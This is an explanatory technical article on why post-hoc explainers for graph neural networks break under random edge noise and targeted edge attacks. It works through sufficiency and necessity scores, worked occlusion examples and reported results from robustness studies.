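# Explaining graph neural networks when the graph is noisy or attacked: why post-hoc explanations break, and what information-bottleneck explainers repair

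## What is a post-hoc explanation of a graph neural network, and when has it broken?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of numbers describing each node. Researchers train GNNs to predict whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria, which users of a social network are malicious, or which group of species a network of proteins comes from. The output is a label with a probability, which doesn't show which part of the graph influenced the prediction.

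A post-hoc explainer is a method run on a trained model, without changing it, to identify the part of the graph behind a particular prediction. That part, a small set of edges and the nodes they join, is called the explanatory subgraph. The alternative is a model simple enough to interpret directly, but Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* that such models are usually less accurate.

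Real-world graphs contain errors, and sometimes a person has a motive to add false ones deliberately. A few wrong edges can change the explanatory subgraph without changing the prediction. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the explanation was supposed to do.

### From a molecule to a prediction

A molecule can be represented as a graph. One example has a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen bonded to two oxygens) attached to one of the carbons. Leaving out hydrogens, its nine atoms are the nodes and its nine bonds are the edges. The adjacency matrix $A$ is a 9-by-9 table with $a_{ij}=1$ where a bond joins atoms $i$ and $j$, and 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per atom. With three columns for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, the nitrogen's row is (0, 1, 0).

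The network then passes messages along the bonds. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one round into three computations:

$$m_{ij} = \text{MSG}(h_i, h_j), \qquad M_i = \text{AGG}(\{m_{ij} : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}), \qquad h_i' = \text{UPDATE}(M_i, h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the current vector of node $i$, which starts as its row of $X$, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbours. Suppose that each message is the neighbour's vector and that AGG is a sum. The nitrogen then receives one carbon and two oxygens, a total of (1, 0, 2), and UPDATE merges this with its own (0, 1, 0). A real network also multiplies by learned weights and applies a non-linear function, but after one round the nitrogen's vector still encodes "a nitrogen next to one carbon and two oxygens". After a second round, the vector of the carbon that holds the nitro group also reflects the oxygens two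 bonds away. With $L$ rounds, each node's vector depends on everything within $L$ edges of it.

In a graph convolutional network, a common kind of GNN, one round computes $H' = \sigma(\tilde{A} H W)$. Here $H$ stacks the node vectors, $W$ holds the learned weights, $\sigma$ is the non-linear function, and $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-link added to every node and the rows and columns rescaled. To classify the whole molecule, the network pools the final node vectors, for example by adding them up, and converts the result into class probabilities.

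### What an explainer takes in and returns

An explainer takes the trained model $f$, a graph $G$ and the label $y$ that the model assigns to it. Most of the newer ones work through an edge mask $M$, a score between 0 and 1 for each edge. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, write their common objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \ell(f(G_M), y) + \mathcal{C}(M)$$

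where $G_M$ is the graph with every edge weighted by its mask value. The prediction loss $\ell$ is small when the model still outputs $y$ on the weighted graph. $\mathcal{C}(M)$ is a constraint on the mask, often a penalty on its total size. Without one, a mask of all ones would reproduce the prediction exactly and explain nothing. The explainer lowers $\mathcal{L}$ by gradient descent and then keeps the $k$ edges with the highest values: $E_S = \text{top}_k(M)$.

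Fractional weights let the explainer use gradient descent instead of searching through every subset of edges. A typical molecule in Mutag, a benchmark of 4,337 molecules sorted by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, has about 31 edges and therefore over two billion possible subsets. A person still has to choose the size limit. Ying and colleagues set theirs to the size of the known answer on synthetic graphs and to 10 on real ones.

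GNNExplainer's version of the objective starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty: $H(Y) = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$ is zero when the model is certain of one class and largest when all classes are equally likely. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph $G_S$ that maximises

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

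Training is over, so $H(Y)$ is constant. The explainer only has to minimize the second term, which means finding a small subgraph on which the model's output is least uncertain.

However, entropy is also low when the subgraph leads the model to give high probability to the *wrong* class. To explain a particular label, Ying and colleagues replace entropy with cross-entropy, $-\log P(Y = y \mid G_S)$, which is small only when the model gives high probability to that label. If the model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 from the subgraph alone, the loss is 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69. This is the prediction loss $\ell$ of the general objective. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this loss captures whether a subgraph is sufficient for the prediction. It does not depend on what the model would do if the subgraph were missing.

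### Six standard explainers

Six explainers recur in the experiments on corrupted graphs, and they get their scores in quite different ways.

Researchers adapted two older methods, GradCAM and Integrated Gradients, to graphs. GradCAM computes a weighted sum of the entries in each node's last-layer vector, with weights that come from the gradient of the prediction (how strongly the output responds to a small change). Integrated Gradients instead accumulates gradients for the input features along a path, typically from a blank input to the real one. Neither method needs to learn a mask. Ying and colleagues doubted that gradients suit graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and a gradient describes only small changes.

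GNNExplainer learns a separate edge mask for each graph, with one free parameter per edge, and a second mask over node features. Besides the size penalty, it uses an entropy term that pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the low values.

PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keeps the mutual information objective but replaces the free numbers with one small network shared by all edges and all graphs. This network scores the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ from $z_i$ and $z_j$, the vectors the trained GNN produced for those nodes. It can score the edges of a new graph without retraining. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives PGExplainer's loss as a cross-entropy plus a sparsity penalty, which is an instance of the general objective.

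PGM-Explainer, by Vu and Thai (2020), needs no access to the model's internals. It replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with the average over all nodes, records whether the prediction changes, and repeats this between 400 and 4,000 times. It then uses these records to select the nodes that are statistically associated with the prediction and fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which. Its output is a set of nodes, each either included or excluded, which the benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) calls a "hard mask". Anyone comparing it with methods that score edges has to convert this output first.

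*Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces ReFine, which trains a separate scoring network for each class. An extra loss term makes explanations similar within a class and different between classes. ReFine then fine-tunes on the single graph being explained. During fine-tuning, it samples edges by score instead of simply taking the top ones, because edges can matter jointly. For example, two nitrogen–oxygen bonds from one nitro group are better evidence of mutagenicity than two from different groups.

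### Sufficiency and necessity

To compare explainers, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *V-InFoR*, the paper that introduced the explainer of that name for corrupted graphs, use two conditions. Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's prediction on the full graph, and $X_S$, $A_S$ for the features and edges of the explanatory subgraph. The subgraph is *sufficient* if the model makes the same prediction from it alone, and *necessary* if the prediction changes once it is gone:

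$$\arg\max_c P(c \mid X_S, A_S) = \hat{y}, \qquad \arg\max_c P(c \mid X - X_S, A - A_S) \neq \hat{y}$$

Neither condition implies the other. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the model to classify it as mutagenic, each group is sufficient but not necessary. A single bond inside a molecule's only nitro group may be necessary but not sufficient.

The sufficiency score $P_S$ is the share of test graphs whose explanation meets the first condition, and the necessity score $P_N$ is the share that meets the second. $F_{NS}$ is their harmonic mean:

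$$P_S = \frac{\#\{\text{sufficient}\}}{|\mathcal{G}_{test}|}, \qquad P_N = \frac{\#\{\text{necessary}\}}{|\mathcal{G}_{test}|}, \qquad F_{NS} = \frac{2\,P_S\,P_N}{P_S + P_N}$$

$F_{NS}$ is the harmonic mean of $P_S$ and $P_N$, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. With $P_S = 0.90$ and $P_N = 0.10$, $F_{NS}$ is $0.18/1.00 = 0.18$, where an ordinary average would give 0.50. Wang, Yin and colleagues report similar values for GNNExplainer on Mutag molecules with 20% random noise in their edges, with a $P_S$ of 0.89, a $P_N$ of 0.11 and an $F_{NS}$ of 0.19. They conclude that sufficiency is easier to satisfy than necessity. In this range, nearly all the change in $F_{NS}$ comes from $P_N$.

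Both scores compare the model's own predictions with each other, so neither uses the true label. Both also require running the model on graphs with parts removed, which may be unlike any graph in its training data.

### Ground-truth explanations

A different kind of check needs graphs whose right answer is known in advance. Wang, Wu and colleagues built BA-3Motifs for this purpose. It has 3,000 graphs, each of which starts from a random base that the Barabási–Albert model generates (new nodes link preferentially to nodes that already have many links). To each base they attached one of three motifs: a house, a cycle or a grid. The motif fixes the class, so the motif's edges $G^*_S$ are the ground-truth explanation. The score is recall, the average share of those edges among an explainer's top $N$:

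$$\text{Recall@}N = \mathbb{E}_G\left[\,|G_S \cap G^*_S| \,/\, |G^*_S|\,\right]$$

BA-2motif is a smaller, related dataset with 1,000 graphs and only the house and cycle motifs, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it. The similarly named BA3Motifs is a different dataset that includes a triangle motif. Real molecules provide only an approximate ground truth. Chemists know that the groups NO₂ and NH₂ cause mutations, so an explainer that highlights them looks right, but no one constructed the labels to depend on those groups alone.

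Even on synthetic graphs, ground truth describes how people built the dataset, which does not establish what the model uses. The GNNs trained on BA-3Motifs classify the test graphs perfectly, but they may still rely on only a corner of the grid motif. Vu and Thai found this problem on some of their synthetic datasets, where the model could identify a node's role from only part of its motif. When they let PGM-Explainer return fewer nodes than the motif contains, its precision on one dataset rose from 0.885 to 0.942.

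An explainer's results also depend on which GNN it explains. In *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024), PGExplainer finds both BA-2motif motifs when the model is a graph convolutional network but misses one when it is a graph isomorphism network, another common design. The explainer could be wrong, or it could be describing the model accurately, since a model can separate two classes by detecting one motif and treating its absence as evidence for the other. Recall against the ground truth cannot distinguish these two cases.

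### Minor and severe corruption

Structural corruption means adding edges to a graph or removing them, by accident or on purpose. Wang, Yin and colleagues classify it by its effect on the prediction of the model $f$. Corruption that turns $G$ into $G'$ is minor if the prediction stays the same, $f(G') = f(G)$, and severe if it changes. This definition doesn't depend on how many edges are corrupted, so changing one well-placed edge can be severe while changing a fifth of all edges can be minor.

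Intent does not determine whether corruption is minor or severe either. For minor corruption, Wang, Yin and colleagues flipped 20% of edges at random (a flip deletes an existing edge or adds a missing one) and kept the graphs whose predictions did not change. For severe corruption, they ran GRABNEL, an attack algorithm that searches for prediction-changing edits, and let it alter up to 10% of the edges. But deliberate attacks can also be minor. Li, Geisler and colleagues and Li, Pang and colleagues both designed attacks that change the explanation while keeping the prediction fixed. Li, Pang and colleagues give a hypothetical example from a social network. A GNN correctly flags a malicious user, and the sensible explanation is the user's links to other malicious users. An attacker adds links from that account to ordinary people. The flag stays, but the explainer now points to the ordinary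 people, and a moderator may take action against them.

A user who has only the corrupted graph cannot tell whether the corruption is minor or severe, because that requires the model's prediction on the clean graph. Wang, Yin and colleagues still expect a robust explainer to treat the two differently. It should leave out minor corruption, which is redundant because it does not change the prediction, and include severe corruption, which caused the new prediction. In their example of the second case, a BA-3Motifs graph originally contains a grid. The corruption breaks the grid and the model now predicts "house", so the explainer should highlight the house rather than the remains of the grid.

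The second demand is reasonable but limited. An explanation accounts for the prediction the model made on the graph it received, so if the prediction changes, the explanation should change too. But an explanatory subgraph contains only edges that exist in that graph. If the corruption only deleted edges, the subgraph cannot include them, and the explainer can at best show what the model relied on after the deletion.

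The first demand is harder to justify, because a model can predict the same label for different reasons. If a second nitro group is added to a molecule, the prediction will probably still be "mutagenic", but it may now depend partly or wholly on the new group, in which case an accurate explanation has to include that group. Li, Geisler and colleagues are careful to say that they "hypothesize" that small, prediction-preserving edits very likely keep the essence of what the model learned.

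### Three ways to be broken

An explanation can break in at least three ways. It is unstable if small edits to the graph change it a lot without changing the prediction. It is unfaithful if it misrepresents what the model used. It is incorrect against the ground truth if it misses the structure that determines the label by construction.

An explainer can easily have one of these properties without the others. One that returned the same $k$ edges whatever the model did would be perfectly stable but worthless. Tracking every change in the model's evidence would make an explainer faithful, but also unstable if the model jumps between redundant cues. A faithful explanation of a model that recognises grids by one corner will score badly on recall because it leaves out the rest of the grid.

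Measured scores diverge in the same way. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with a plain gradient baseline on BA-3Motifs. GNNExplainer scored slightly higher, 0.528 to 0.518, on how often the explanatory subgraph alone recovers the model's prediction, averaged over subgraph sizes. This measure is closely related to $P_S$. GNNExplainer scored much lower on Recall@5, 0.157 to 0.243, though no method could reach 1 because even a house motif has six edges. Which explainer is better depends on which kind of breakage one cares about.

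$F_{NS}$ fits the second sense because it is a proxy for faithfulness. It does not compare the explanations from before and after corruption, so an explainer could return entirely different edges after corruption and keep the same score.

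## Why can a few edges change an explanation but not the prediction?

A GNN predicts the class with the highest score, so the scores can change a lot without changing the prediction, as long as the same class stays highest. An explanation depends on many more comparisons, because the explainer ranks every edge and keeps the top $k$. Any shift that swaps two edges across the cut-off changes the explanation.

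The prediction and the explanation are each protected by a gap between scores. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's score for the predicted class and its score for the runner-up. If corruption moves each class score by less than $m/2$, the label can't change. Let $g$ be the difference between the $k$-th and the $(k+1)$-th highest edge scores. If corruption moves each edge score by less than $g/2$, and no added edge scores high enough to enter the top $k$, the explanatory subgraph can't change. Training tends to widen $m$, since the loss falls as the model gives the right label a higher probability. But nothing in the GNN's training acts on $g$, so a model can be very confident about a graph in which the tenth and eleventh highest edge scores are almost equal.

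Such ties are likely when a graph contains redundant evidence. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is sufficient for the prediction, a size penalty pushes the explainer to keep only one, even though their scores are nearly equal. A slight change elsewhere in the molecule can then switch which group it keeps, but the prediction is especially stable because it would hold with either group alone.

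### A worked example

Suppose a node's output is the average of its neighbours' values, and the model labels the node positive if that output exceeds 0.5. If the neighbours have values 3, 0 and 0, the output is 1 and the label is positive.

A simple way to score an edge is to remove it and record how far the output falls. This is the occlusion score, which He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write as

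$$\text{Occ}(i,j) = \Phi(G) - \Phi(G \setminus (i,j))$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's output. Removing the edge to 3 leaves 0 and 0, so the mean falls from 1 to 0 and the edge scores 1. Removing either of the other edges leaves 3 and 0, which raises the mean to 1.5, so those edges score −0.5.

Now someone adds a neighbour with value 5. The mean becomes $8/4 = 2$ and the label is still positive. Removing the edge to 3 leaves 0, 0 and 5, which now lowers the mean by only 0.33, to 1.67. Removing the new edge lowers it by 1, back to 1.

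| Edge to the neighbour with value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 (each of two) | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| 5 | not in the graph | 1 |

An explainer that returns one edge would have returned the edge to 3 before and now returns the edge to 5. The two explanations share no edges, yet the label stayed the same and the mean moved further from the threshold.

A little algebra shows why one new edge affects all the others. If a node has $d$ neighbours with mean $\mu$, the edge to a neighbour with value $x$ scores

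$$\text{Occ} = \frac{x - \mu}{d - 1}$$

The neighbour's value of 3 stayed the same, but $\mu$ and $d$ both changed, so every edge got a new score. If the added value had been 13 instead of 5, the mean would be 4 and the edge to 3 would score −0.33, so an edge that supported the label in the original graph would count against it.

The new ranking is faithful to the model, because the output on the corrupted graph depends more on the 5 than on the 3. An explainer that kept returning the edge to 3 would be more stable but less faithful, so an unstable explanation is not necessarily the explainer's error. The new top edge is not necessary for the label, since the mean without it is still 1. This affects how to interpret $P_N$.

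In the hypothetical social network of Li, Pang and colleagues, by contrast, the explainer points to ordinary users whom an attacker has linked to a malicious account. If the new links don't raise the model's "malicious" score, occlusion would rank them near the bottom, and an explainer that puts them at the top is wrong about the model. Distinguishing this case from the averaging example requires removing the edges and running the model again, because comparing the explanations from before and after the attack isn't enough.

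### Explainers that work on the raw graph

Wang, Yin and colleagues sort existing explainers by their input. Some take the raw graph (its features and adjacency matrix), and others take latent representations, the vectors the trained GNN computes for the nodes. They argue that corruption enters through both kinds of input.

Gradient methods are the simplest case of the raw-input route. An edge gradient treats the edge as a weight $\omega_{ij}$, currently equal to 1, and measures $\partial \Phi / \partial \omega_{ij}$, how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight. The explainer computes this on the corrupted adjacency matrix, so a false edge gets its own score and also changes the input at which the other edges' gradients are computed. With a weighted average in the example above, the gradient for each edge is $(x-\mu)/d$. When the neighbour is added, the gradient for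 the edge to 3 falls from 0.67 to 0.25, while the new edge gets 0.75. The ranking changes just as it did under occlusion.

Non-linear functions can make the shift more abrupt. Many GNNs use ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. For example, a unit might add up its neighbours' values, subtract 2 and apply ReLU. With one neighbour of value 3, its output is 1 and the edge has a gradient of 3. Adding a neighbour of value −2 makes the total negative, so the output and both edges' gradients drop to zero. If other units still support the label, the prediction stays the same, but this unit no longer contributes to the edge's score. He et al. point out that removing an edge can switch units on or off unpredictably, and adding one can do the same. Ying et al. note a related problem, that gradients for an adjacency matrix can be very large but only over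 very small intervals.

GNNExplainer also uses gradients to learn its mask on the same corrupted matrix. He et al. prove that if raising an edge's weight from 0 to 1 always increases the model's score for the predicted label, the best mask value for that edge is 1. If raising the weight always decreases the score, the best value is 0. The proof covers a simplified two-class network that sums its neighbours' messages, and it omits GNNExplainer's size and entropy penalties. They call the condition that the score always moves in one direction "quite strong" but found that it held "surprisingly often" in practice.

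A false edge can join the explanation, and it can also change the mask values of the old edges. In a single linear layer that sums its inputs, each edge contributes independently, so a false edge that supports the label joins the explanation without changing the old edges' mask values. When the layer averages its inputs, the effect of each edge depends on the others. In the example with the added value of 13, the other three neighbours average 4.33, so giving more weight to the edge to 3 lowers the mean. With the other edges at full weight, the best mask value for that edge drops from 1 to 0.

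GNNExplainer fits each mask to a single graph, without comparing it with others, so a false edge that raises the predicted probability can get a high value just as a genuine one can. Wang, Yin and colleagues describe this as a risk of overfitting to corruption. The optimisation can also make the explanation change. Ying and colleagues derive their objective by assuming convexity, which would rule out separate local minima, but acknowledge that real GNNs don't satisfy this assumption. An added edge changes the loss surface, so gradient descent may settle in a different minimum even when the old explanation is nearly as good.

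### Explainers that work on node vectors

PGExplainer scores edges using latent node representations. For graph classification, Luo and colleagues compute each edge's score with a shared network, $\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$, where the brackets concatenate the vectors of the edge's two endpoints. An edge's score changes if either vector changes, even when the edge and everything next to it are intact.

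The number of layers determines how far the change spreads. Suppose someone adds an edge between $a$ and $b$ to the graph, and the network sums messages from neighbours. After one round, only the vectors of $a$ and $b$ differ from what they would be without the edge. After two rounds, their neighbours' vectors can differ too, and after $L$ rounds the change can reach every node within $L-1$ hops of either end. In a graph convolutional network, it can reach nodes $L$ hops away, because the network scales each message by the degrees of both nodes. The new edge raises the degree of $a$, which changes its messages to its old neighbours in the first round.

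In a small graph, one added edge can change the vectors of a large share of the nodes. Mutag molecules average about 30 atoms. In a plain chain of 30 atoms, adding a bond between two well-separated atoms can change seven vectors around each end of the new bond in a three-layer graph convolutional network, or 14 in all. These 14 atoms touch 16 of the 29 original bonds, so PGExplainer could score more than half of the bonds differently. The changes may be small, since the effect of one edge often weakens with distance, but a small change is enough to reorder bonds whose scores are nearly tied.

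A false edge can change the explanation without appearing in it. Suppose a node $v$ averages two neighbours, $p$ and $q$, which in turn average the values of their own neighbours, with messages running only towards $v$. At first $p$ has one neighbour of value 4 and $q$ has one of value 3, so the output at $v$ is 3.5. By occlusion, the edge from $v$ to $p$ scores 0.5 and the edge to $q$ scores −0.5. If $p$ then gains a second neighbour with value 0, its average drops to 2 and the output at $v$ drops to 2.5. The label is still positive, but the two scores have swapped, with the edge to $q$ now at 0.5 and the edge to $p$ at −0.5. The added edge is two hops from $v$ and has a negative score itself, so the new explanation alone doesn't show what caused the change.

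PGExplainer is more exposed still when it explains a node's label instead of a whole graph's. Luo and colleagues then add the vector of the target node $v$ to the input for every edge:

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

A false edge that alters $z_v$ can therefore change every score in that explanation, even for edges whose endpoints have not changed.

PGExplainer shares one scoring network across many graphs and doesn't adjust its parameters after training, so unlike GNNExplainer, it can't overfit to the false edges of the graph it explains. But corruption can produce node vectors unlike any in the scoring network's training data, and its scores may then be unreliable. ReFine has the same problem, and its last step, fine-tuning on the single graph, brings back some of the risk of overfitting.

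### Fixed budgets and constraints on shape

Keeping a fixed number $k$ of edges can change the explanation even if no existing edge's score changes. Suppose the node in the first example added up its neighbours' values instead of averaging them. The edge to 3 would score 3 both before and after the corruption, and the new edge would score 5. With $k=1$, the edge to 3 would still drop out, but only because the new edge scores higher and takes the only place.

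Keeping every edge whose score reaches a threshold, instead of a fixed number of edges, would solve this part of the problem for the summing node. With a threshold of 1, its explanation would grow from one edge to two and still include the old one. For the averaging node, the score of the old edge falls from 1 to 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove that edge just as $k=1$ did.

Attackers can exploit the limit without deleting any edge of the clean explanatory subgraph. Li, Pang and colleagues forbid such deletions in their attacks because they would be a trivial way to change the explanation. They count how many of the $k$ original edges are missing from the new explanation. An edge that falls from rank $k$ to rank $k+1$ counts as much as one that falls to the bottom.

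Luo and colleagues also describe a softer budget for PGExplainer, a penalty of $\text{ReLU}(\sum \hat{e}_{ij} - B)$, where $\hat{e}_{ij}$ is the mask value of an edge and $B$ is the budget. The penalty is zero until the mask values add up to more than $B$. If they already add up to $B$, a false edge with a mask value near 1 takes the total over the limit, and the penalty's gradient then pushes the values of other edges down.

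Wang, Yin and colleagues raise a different objection to size limits. Under severe corruption, the false edges cause the new prediction, so they belong in the explanation, but nobody knows in advance how many there are. In their example from solubility analysis, the group that alters a molecule may be a single chlorine atom (–Cl) or a group of ten carbons and nine hydrogens (–C₁₀H₉). One bond attaches the chlorine, while the larger group needs at least 19 bonds to hold its atoms together and join them to the molecule. An explainer that must select ten edges has to add nine unrelated bonds in the first case and leave out almost half of the relevant ones in the second.

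Penalties on total size work badly when corruption is scattered across many edges. GNNExplainer's usual penalty adds a fixed amount $\alpha$ for each unit of mask value. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and ten false edges each reduce the prediction loss by 0.03, together they reduce it by 0.3, which is perhaps enough to account for the new label. But each edge adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so the explainer drops all ten. It would keep a single unrelated edge that reduces the loss by 0.06. When corruption is minor, the same penalty can be useful because it removes weak, harmless edges, so a fixed $\alpha$ can't suit both situations.

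Constraints on connectivity have a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues propose one for pairs of edges that share a node. If the two edges have mask values $s$ and $t$, the penalty is their cross-entropy:

$$-s\log t - (1-s)\log(1-t)$$

The connectivity penalty for two adjacent edges is 0.33 if both have mask values of 0.9, but 2.08 if one has 0.9 and the other 0.1. The penalty therefore favours connected motifs, such as a house or a nitro group. If the corruption consists of single edges in different parts of the graph, the explainer can reduce the penalty only by lowering the values of those edges or raising the values of uncorrupted edges beside them. Luo and colleagues made the budget and connectivity terms optional and left them out of their main comparison, so this problem affects PGExplainer only when a user turns them on.

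### What the theoretical bounds cover

In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) derived upper bounds on how much some explanations can change when the graph changes slightly. They call an explanation stable if it stays close to the original when someone adds slight noise to a node's features, or rewires its edges with a small probability, without affecting the model's prediction. Their bounds cover three methods: VanillaGrad, which uses the gradient of the model's loss with respect to a node's features; GraphMASK, which learns which edges the model can do without at each layer; and GraphLIME, which fits a simpler model to a node's neighbourhood to find the important features. They also tested GNNExplainer and PGExplainer but derived no stability bound for either.

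The proofs rely on Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For VanillaGrad, the bound is

$$\|\nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f\| \le \gamma_3 \|x_{u'} - x_u\|$$

where $x_u$ and $x_{u'}$ are the node's features before and after the perturbation and $\gamma_3$ is a product that includes the sizes of the network's weight matrices. Larger weights permit a less stable explanation.

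The right-hand side of the bound contains only features. If an attacker changes edges but leaves the node's features alone, it equals zero, which would mean that the explanation can't change. This happens because Agarwal and colleagues drop the term for the node's neighbours from the proof, on the grounds that rewiring is rare. In their formula for the gradient, that term sits inside a sigmoid function, $\sigma(W_a x_u + W_n \sum_v x_v)$. If both weights are 1 and the node's own feature is 0, raising the sum over the neighbours from 0 to 2 raises the sigmoid from 0.50 to 0.88, and the gradient changes with it. The bound therefore covers noise in the features but not changes to the graph's structure. The proof also assumes that the predicted probabilities stay fixed, which is a stronger condition than keeping the same label.

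The GraphMASK bound comes closer to the problem:

$$|z'_{uv} - z_{uv}| \le \gamma_4 \|q'_{uv} - q_{uv}\|$$

Here $z_{uv}$ is the edge's score at one layer and $q_{uv}$ joins the vectors of its two endpoints. Added edges alter these vectors, so structural corruption enters the inequality through $q_{uv}$. PGExplainer's scoring network is also a fixed function of node vectors, so a bound of the same form should hold for it. But the bound doesn't limit how far an added edge can move $q_{uv}$, so it shows only that the scores are stable if the GNN's vectors are. A bound on the scores also guarantees that the top $k$ edges stay the same only if it is smaller than $g/2$, half the gap at the cut-off.

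GraphLIME's bound assumes infinitesimal noise in one feature, treating the square of that noise as zero, and doesn't cover changes to edges. So none of the three bounds limits how much an explanation can change when someone adds or removes a given number of edges.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the bounds on a graph of German bank customers and found no violations, but they used random perturbations. Li, Geisler and colleagues' main reservation about the analysis is that it leaves out perturbations optimised to change the explanation while preserving the prediction. The argument for dropping the neighbour term assumes that edges are rewired rarely and at random, so it doesn't apply to an attacker. The attacker can search for an edge that moves the vectors a long way, or one that acts where two scores are nearly tied.

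## How much damage do random noise and targeted attacks do?

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 measured how much random noise and targeted attacks harm standard explainers. The two that attacked explanations directly found that changing a few edges is enough to seriously damage them. The results for random noise look contradictory, since it lowered explainers' scores by nearly a third in one study and had almost no effect in another.

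### Noise in a fifth of the edges

In a preliminary test, Wang, Yin and colleagues ran the six standard explainers on BA-3Motifs. Compared with clean graphs, the average $F_{NS}$ fell by 31.15% after 20% random flips that left the prediction unchanged, and by 40.64% after 10%-budget GRABNEL attacks that changed it.

Individual explainers differ widely from these averages. The paper's later tests on BA-3Motifs, which use the same noise ratio and attack budget, report each explainer's score after corruption and how far it fell. Adding the two gives the clean score, and dividing the fall by the clean score gives the relative fall.

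| Explainer | $F_{NS}$ before and after 20% noise | Fall | $F_{NS}$ before and after GRABNEL (10%) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.51 → 0.40 | 22% | 0.54 → 0.15 | 73% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.60 → 0.42 | 30% | 0.60 → 0.34 | 44% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.51 → 0.38 | 27% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 25% |
| PGExplainer | 0.48 → 0.34 | 29% | 0.52 → 0.43 | 17% |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.54 → 0.35 | 35% | 0.53 → 0.31 | 41% |
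| ReFine | 0.59 → 0.40 | 33% | 0.59 → 0.34 | 43% |

Scores fall by 29% and 40% on average, close to the preliminary figures. Wang, Yin and colleagues don't mention filtering these graphs by prediction, so either set may mix minor and severe corruption. The same explainer's clean scores also differ by up to 0.04 between the two tests, so a gap of a few points means little. Still, the attack cut GradCAM's score by almost three quarters and PGExplainer's by only a sixth.

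The noise mainly lowered necessity. With noise, the six explainers had sufficiency scores ($P_S$) between 0.83 and 0.87 and necessity scores ($P_N$) between 0.21 and 0.28. Integrated Gradients had an $F_{NS}$ of 0.60 on clean graphs, so its $P_N$ there must have been at least 0.43, even if its $P_S$ was perfect. With noise, its $P_N$ was 0.28. By the same calculation, PGExplainer's $P_N$ fell from at least 0.31 to 0.21. Removing the explanatory subgraph therefore changed the prediction less often than on clean graphs. The explainers may have chosen worse edges, or the noise may have left the model with redundant evidence, in which case even a faithful explanation would lose necessity.

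The attack results have the same pattern. When the GRABNEL budget rose from 5% to 10%, $P_N$ fell and $P_S$ rose for all six explainers (for GNNExplainer, $P_S$ rose from 0.56 to 0.86). Wang, Yin and colleagues nevertheless write that all the metrics decrease. At the 10% budget, GradCAM had a $P_S$ of 0.87 and a $P_N$ of 0.08. Its explanations were usually enough to reproduce the prediction, but the model predicted the same label without them in 92% of the graphs.

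Random noise can damage explanations more than an attack on the prediction does. On Mutag, 20% random noise cut the six $F_{NS}$ scores by 56% to 64%. The GRABNEL attack, with a 10% budget, cut them by at most 13%, and cut GradCAM's score by less than 1%. GRABNEL targets the predicted label, so any damage to the explanation is a side effect. An attacker who wanted to mislead readers of the explanation would search for different perturbations.

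### Two well-chosen edges

Li, Pang and colleagues studied such an attacker, who knows which loss the explainer minimises and sees the edges it returns, but does not know their mask values, the explainer's internal parameters or the details of its training. They have in mind explainers that run as online services, such as a tool for finding new uses for existing drugs, where a user submits a graph and receives a picture of its important part.

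The attack must keep every edge of the original explanatory subgraph, stay within the budget for changed edges, barely alter the distribution of node degrees, and leave the GNN's predicted label correct. The score is the share of the original explanatory edges missing from the new explanation.

The Mutag experiment used 40 correctly classified molecules. Each explanation contained ten edges, and the attacks could change at most two edges per molecule. The baseline changed two edges at random under the same constraints. The experiment also tested the altered graphs on four explainers that the attack had not targeted. CAM traces the prediction back through the last layer, SA uses gradients, GraphSVX fits a simple surrogate model, and GEM trains a network to generate explanations.

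| Explainer | Replaced after two random changes | Replaced after two targeted changes |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.55% | 64.80% |
| PGExplainer | 44.66% | 64.80% |
| CAM (transfer) | 18.45% | 37.50% |
| SA (transfer) | 17.70% | 53.50% |
| GraphSVX (transfer) | 14.85% | 34.50% |
| GEM (transfer) | 11.40% | 39.50% |

Two targeted changes to the graph replaced between six and seven of the ten explanatory edges for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. GSAT, an explainer based on the information bottleneck, did no better. For the four explainers the attack did not target, the same altered graphs replaced two to three and a half times as many edges as random changes did, so the weakness is not specific to one explainer's loss function. In Li, Pang and colleagues' drawn examples for PGExplainer, the new explanation was sometimes a connected subgraph elsewhere in the graph and sometimes disconnected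 pieces.

The attack also takes little computing time, about four seconds per Mutag graph on a laptop without a graphics processor. It is hard to notice as well. When Li, Pang and colleagues compared the altered graphs with the originals using two standard measures of graph similarity, every pair scored above 0.95. On Mutag, at most 4.2% of the candidate graphs changed the prediction of the model that GNNExplainer or PGExplainer was explaining, and the attack discarded those.

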